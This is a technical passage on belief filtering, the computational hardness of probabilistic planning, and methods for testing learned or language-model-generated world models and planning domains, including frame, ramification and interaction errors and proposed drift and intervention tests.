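Boyen and Koller's method still updates every cluster at every step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks (Extended Abstract)*, bring back the sleeping dog strategy by working out which clusters they can skip updating after an action. They call a fact *passive* under an action if it can change only when one of certain other facts changes. In a robot arm with three joints, turning the first joint also changes the direction of the other two, but turning the third leaves the first two where they are.

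A program can provably skip a cluster without losing accuracy if all the cluster's facts are passive, the clusters do not overlap, and no same-time arrows run between them. If such arrows run between clusters, the program also has to update any cluster that a chain of changes could reach, and the result is approximate.

A test of the method used a simulated warehouse with four robots and about 10⁴⁵ states. The method often updated fewer than half of the clusters. It was 49% faster than Boyen and Koller's method when the robots were controlled centrally and 17% faster when they were not. The robots completed about as many tasks with either method.

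A fact is passive only if it cannot change while untouched. If the modeller gives every fact a persistence of 0.99999, no fact is passive and the program cannot skip any updates. For facts that end independently at a constant rate, however, the program can postpone their updates. It records when it last updated each fact and, when a question next involves that fact, multiplies its probability by the persistence raised to the number of steps since then. After 1,000 steps, a fact that was certainly true has a probability of 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

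### Sampling

A program can also represent its beliefs as a collection of sampled states, each a complete description of how the world might be. The sleeping dog strategy works within each sample because every fact in it has a definite value. The vase is fragile in about 8,000 of 10,000 samples and can break only in those, so the links between facts need no special treatment.

Sampling introduces random error. With 10,000 independent samples, an estimate near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.004, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Observations reduce the number of useful samples, because the program has to discard or down-weight those that do not fit. An observation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 leaves about one useful sample out of 10,000. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy warn in the longer version of their article, *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian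 Networks* (2014), that the number of samples needed can grow drastically when the process is very random. One remedy they describe is to sample some facts and calculate the rest exactly. For the vase, a program could sample only whether it is fragile and then calculate the probability that it is broken, which is 0.99 for a fragile vase after two drops.

### How hard planning is

No method can be both exact and fast for every compact model, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied models written as two-step networks or outcome lists. The simplest task they studied is to decide whether a fixed sequence of actions reaches the goal with more than a required probability. They proved that this is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true under most assignments of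 true and false to its variables.

A plan can set 30 facts by coin flips and then check a logical formula over them one clause at a time. Its probability of success is the share of the 2³⁰ possible assignments that satisfy the formula. The model is short, but no known method calculates that share quickly for every formula.

Finding a good plan is harder than evaluating one, because a program must also search through the candidates. If plan size is unlimited, deciding whether a good enough plan exists provably takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers expect, but have not proved, that there is also no fast method for evaluating a fixed plan or finding a short one. With a full transition table, a program can solve the unlimited problem in time polynomial in the table's size, but the table grows exponentially with the number of facts.

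Evaluating a fixed plan is hard mainly when its probability of success is very close to the required threshold. As Littman and colleagues note, drawing a next state from a compact model is easy, so a program can simulate a plan 10,000 times and estimate that probability to within about 0.01, however many facts the model has. Simulation helps less with finding a plan, because 20 actions allow about 10¹³ plans of ten steps.

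## Testing a model that was learned or machine-written

Few people now write a large model of actions entirely by hand. A program can estimate the tables from records of past actions. A language model can write planning operators or a simulator from a description, or predict the next state itself. The same three problems arise in these models as in hand-written ones, but nobody has considered each arrow and persistence entry, so the errors are found only through testing.

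### Estimating a two-step network

Friedman, Murphy and Russell (2013), in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks*, explain how to estimate a two-step network from records of every fact at every step. If the arrows are known, the probabilities can be estimated by counting. For example, the estimated probability that turning lock 1 opens it when it is closed is the fraction of turns of the closed lock that opened it.

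The program chooses the arrows by scoring each candidate network. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the records, minus (ln N)/2 for each independent number in its tables, where N is the number of recorded steps. Without this penalty, the network with every possible arrow would usually score highest, because adding an arrow never makes the fit worse.

Suppose the records contain 200 turns of a closed lock, half on red suitcases and half on blue ones, and the lock opened 92 times on red and 88 times on blue. Adding an arrow from colour to lock improves the fit by 0.45 but carries a penalty of 2.65, so the program leaves it out. If the counts were 98 and 82, the improvement would be 8.07 and the program would include the arrow. The penalty also delays the detection of weak but real influences. If 92% and 88% were the true rates, the program would typically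 add the arrow only after about 1,700 turns.

There are too many networks to score them all, so the program starts with one and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses a single arrow, choosing the change that raises the score most. It can stop at a network that no single change improves, even if a better one exists.

Rows with few records need extra care. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), which learns one network per action, adds *pseudo-counts*, imaginary cases that keep a handful of trials from producing probabilities of 0 or 1. Poorly chosen pseudo-counts can make the estimated persistence too low. Suppose the colour stayed the same in all 20 recorded turns, and the program adds one imaginary case of change and one of no change. The estimated persistence is 21/22 ≈ 0.955, and with 50 such facts the chance that all of them persist through one step is only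 0.10. Friedman and colleagues instead take the pseudo-counts from a prior network. If that network gives each fact a persistence of 0.999, and the prior again has the weight of two cases, the estimate is 0.9999.

### Facts that always change together

Suppose the lock has a green light and, unlike the earlier lock, never fails. Every recorded turn starts with the lock closed and the light off, and ends with the lock open and the light on. Three networks fit these records equally well:

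| Network | If someone pries the lock open | If someone disables the light and then turns the lock |
|---|---|---|
| The lock switches on the light | Light comes on | Lock opens |
| The light releases the lock | Light stays off | Lock stays closed |
| The turn causes both separately | Light stays off | Lock opens |

In the first network the light is an indirect effect of the turn, and in the third it is a direct effect. The modeller cannot tell which network is right from more records of ordinary turns. Friedman and colleagues point out that, under one of their two scoring rules, networks that imply the same independences always receive the same score. The modeller needs cases in which someone set one of the two facts from outside.

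A model can predict accurately even when many of its causal arrows are wrong. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts how several objects in a scene will move and learns which objects influence which. Removing the penalty on arrows raised the mean squared prediction error only from 0.00029 to 0.00035, but it raised the average number of wrong arrows from 1.4 to 16.4 because the network then linked every pair of objects.

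A penalty can also remove arrows that matter. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) found that in robot benchmarks most possible dependencies are present in at least some states. Dependencies change with the situation, for instance when a robot touches something. A block's position depends on the arm only during contact, so a program built from few records of contact may leave out that arrow and predict that the block stays put when the arm hits it.

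### Combinations missing from the records

Good drivers always brake at red lights, so a model trained on records of their driving can learn that cars at red lights stop. It can then predict every recorded case correctly while ignoring the pedals. A planner that uses this model to consider accelerating at a red light will conclude that the car stops. *AnyGoal* (2026) shows that a model that ignores actions cannot be right about new pairings of familiar states and actions if the actions make a difference, and recommends testing on such pairings.

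Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of recordings from 210 simulated tasks. They attribute its errors to states and actions that the recordings rarely covered. They could predict where the model would fail, and used those predictions to choose what to record next. As few as 50 more recordings were enough to adapt it to an unfamiliar environment.

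Simultaneous actions are among the rarest cases because there are so many combinations. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) tests a model on combinations of changes withheld from training, though the model has seen each change separately. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares three families of models whose training data covered progressively more kinds of intervention. Their median error on joint interventions fell from 0.179 to 0.130 to 0.050.

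Biologists have run large real tests by activating two genes in a cell at once. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used measurements of 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs. They gave seven deep-learning models all the single activations and half the pairs, and tested them on the other half. The comparison was a formula that uses no data on pairs:

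effect on a gene's activity: (A and B) = (A alone) + (B alone) − (neither)

Activity is on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A and 5.5 with B, the formula predicts 6.5 with both. All seven models had larger errors than the formula. About 4% of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene were *interactions*, cases where the pair's effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. No model was better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change.

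*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 methods and 25 datasets. Simple additive baselines still often did best at predicting the effects of gene pairs when the models had seen both genes singly, and fine-tuned models underestimated the effects of pairs that reinforce each other. For single genes, the correlation between predicted and measured activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, but largely because most genes hardly change. PerturbNet was the best method at identifying which genes had changed, yet its average overlap with the true list was only 0.56. A score over all facts likewise rewards predicting no change. If an action changes three facts out of 1,000, a model that never predicts any change is 99.7% accurate.

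### How small errors add up

Suppose an action does not affect 50 of the facts in a model, and the model predicts each of them correctly 99.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 50 predictions are correct after one step with probability 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78, and throughout ten steps with probability 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08. Raising the ten-step probability to 0.9 would require an accuracy of about 99.98% per fact and step.

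The same 99.5% accuracy per fact is much less harmful if the 50 errors always happen together, in one step out of 200. The model then gets all ten steps right with probability 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95. The average is the same in both cases, so a tester has to run whole sequences to tell them apart.

Errors also compound, because each prediction is the input to the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that planners exploit these errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all fail in reality, and the model wrongly predicts success for 1% of them. The planner finds about ten apparent successes and chooses one.

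Short tests can therefore be misleading. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the MoSim model had fairly low errors at first, but they grew exponentially over longer predictions. Long tests can mislead too if everything comes to rest. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object stopped and became easy to predict.

### Language models that track the state

A language model that predicts the next state has to reproduce the unchanged facts as well as the changed ones. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions from eight planning domains, after sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. As the sequences grew longer, accuracy fell on properties that no action can change, such as which places are connected, but stayed about the same on facts that actions change directly.

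Some questions included ramification constraints, up to four levels deep. For example, a block is "stable" if it is on the table and clear, and it is clear if no other block is on it. Lifting one block can therefore make the block beneath it clear and so stable. When the models had to list the facts themselves, GPT-4o got none of these questions right and o1-preview got 7 of 38 (18.4%). GPT-4o often left out the added facts even though the prompt described them. On true/false questions, where guessing gets half right, it scored 81% after one action and 57% after 19. These scores are imprecise because there were so few questions, and they are not evidence about current models because both models date from 2024.

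Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 one action at a time and had them write out the state of every object before moving to the next. This raised accuracy on questions about effects in one domain, Mystery, from 46% to 91% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. It did not reliably help the smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 58% to 44% in another domain, Depots.

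Wu and Liu sorted the remaining errors by the classic problems. Some were frame errors, in which an unrelated object changed. Others were ramification errors, in which an indirect effect was missing. For example, after a block was moved from the top of another to the table, one model's output listed the moved block as clear but not the block that had been underneath it. Wu and Liu also corrected the wrong answers they noticed in ActionReasoningBench's answer key, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

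*From Word to World* (2025) tested newer models on predicting the next state of text-based environments. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples raised its accuracy in a science simulation from 57% to 73%, but in a simulated web shop accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s. The paper also measured how often action sequences worked out in the model succeed in the real environment, relative to acting there from the start. This is more informative for planning than single-step accuracy.

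### Planning models and simulators that language models write

Alternatively, a language model can write a program that computes the next state. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect and replay such a program. State variables usually keep their values unless the program changes them, as in PPDDL, so an effect the language model forgot again looks the same as no effect.

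*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on descriptions of 101 planning domains. The descriptions named the facts and actions but left the models to infer each action's preconditions and effects. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on each, using a measure that penalises missing and wrong entries. Most errors were omissions. A language model was also an unreliable judge of the generated planning models, hardly agreeing with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

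Automatic checkers mostly catch syntax errors. *Agent2World* (2025), a later system tested on the same benchmark, found that checkers help more planning models run but do little to improve the models' content unless the system also gathers knowledge about the domain. Content errors can stay hidden even when plans succeed. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), o3-mini sometimes omitted the condition that a robot must be holding an object to put it down. The omission matters only when a plan skips picking the object up.

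Text2World does not check whether plans from a generated model work. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does, and that also withholds the list of facts. A missing effect can make a planning model reject a plan that works, and a missing precondition makes it accept a plan that fails, so tests need both kinds of plan. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses plans that must reach the goal and plans that must fail at a stated action after every earlier action succeeds.

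Rare rules are the hardest to test. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had models from the GPT-5.4 family write board game simulators. One game was a small chess variant with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. He left the rule out of the game's description and accepted a simulator if it matched every move in about 40 random games. The chance that none of 40 random games shows the rule is (1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36.

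Nine of 20 simulators passed, each time because the sample happened not to show the rule. Planners using these simulators scored 0.345 per game against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half, compared with 0.499 in an even match and 0.471 for planners using simulators written from the full rules. Checking 180 random games would reduce the chance of missing the rule to 1%, but would not repair the simulator. Even when the examples included the rule's effects, the language models did not infer the rule. In another game, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a strong planner exposed an error that the random games had missed.

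*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar problem with physics. A single program that a language model writes and repairs often matches each step but has the wrong underlying law. Bai and Xiong instead ask for a family of programs, fit the constants to recordings, and choose the program with the smallest error over whole held-out sequences. Their method averaged 91.8% on four control tasks, close to the true simulator's 96.2%, but it could not supply events missing from the recordings, such as collisions.

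### Three tests

1. Change nothing and look for drift. Run the model for as many steps as the longest plan, with an action that does nothing, and count the facts that change. *MemoBench* (2026), which examines a video model, lists typical failures: objects vanish, turn into other objects, jump elsewhere or return to an earlier state. With 50 facts, 300 steps without a single change put the error rate below about 0.0002, if errors are independent. If some facts should lapse by themselves, like the newspaper on the train, compare the number of changes with the expected number. Repeat the test with a harmless action such as painting, since some errors appear only when something happens.

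2. Make one change and trace its consequences. Run the model twice from the same state, once with the action and once without, using the same random draws. Every difference should be a direct effect or follow from one, and every expected consequence should appear. Turning lock 1 should open the case if lock 2 is open, and change only lock 1 if it is not. Then force the case open with a crowbar and check that the locks stay closed. Include rare states that a planner would seek out.

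3. Do two things at once and compare with each alone. This takes four runs from the same state: neither action, each one separately, and both. The last column of the table below is the result for both, minus the two single results, plus the result for neither.

| Outcome | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block is painted (paint block, close door) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
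| Case opens (turn lock 1, turn lock 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | +0.81 |
| Soup spills (lift left side, lift right side) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | −1.805 |

A model that gives an interaction of 0 for the suitcase or the soup has learned only to add the actions' separate effects. If the correct interaction is unknown, someone has to carry out the two actions together to find it. Pairs that affect the same fact, directly or indirectly, should be tested first, because adding their separate effects is most likely to give the wrong answer.
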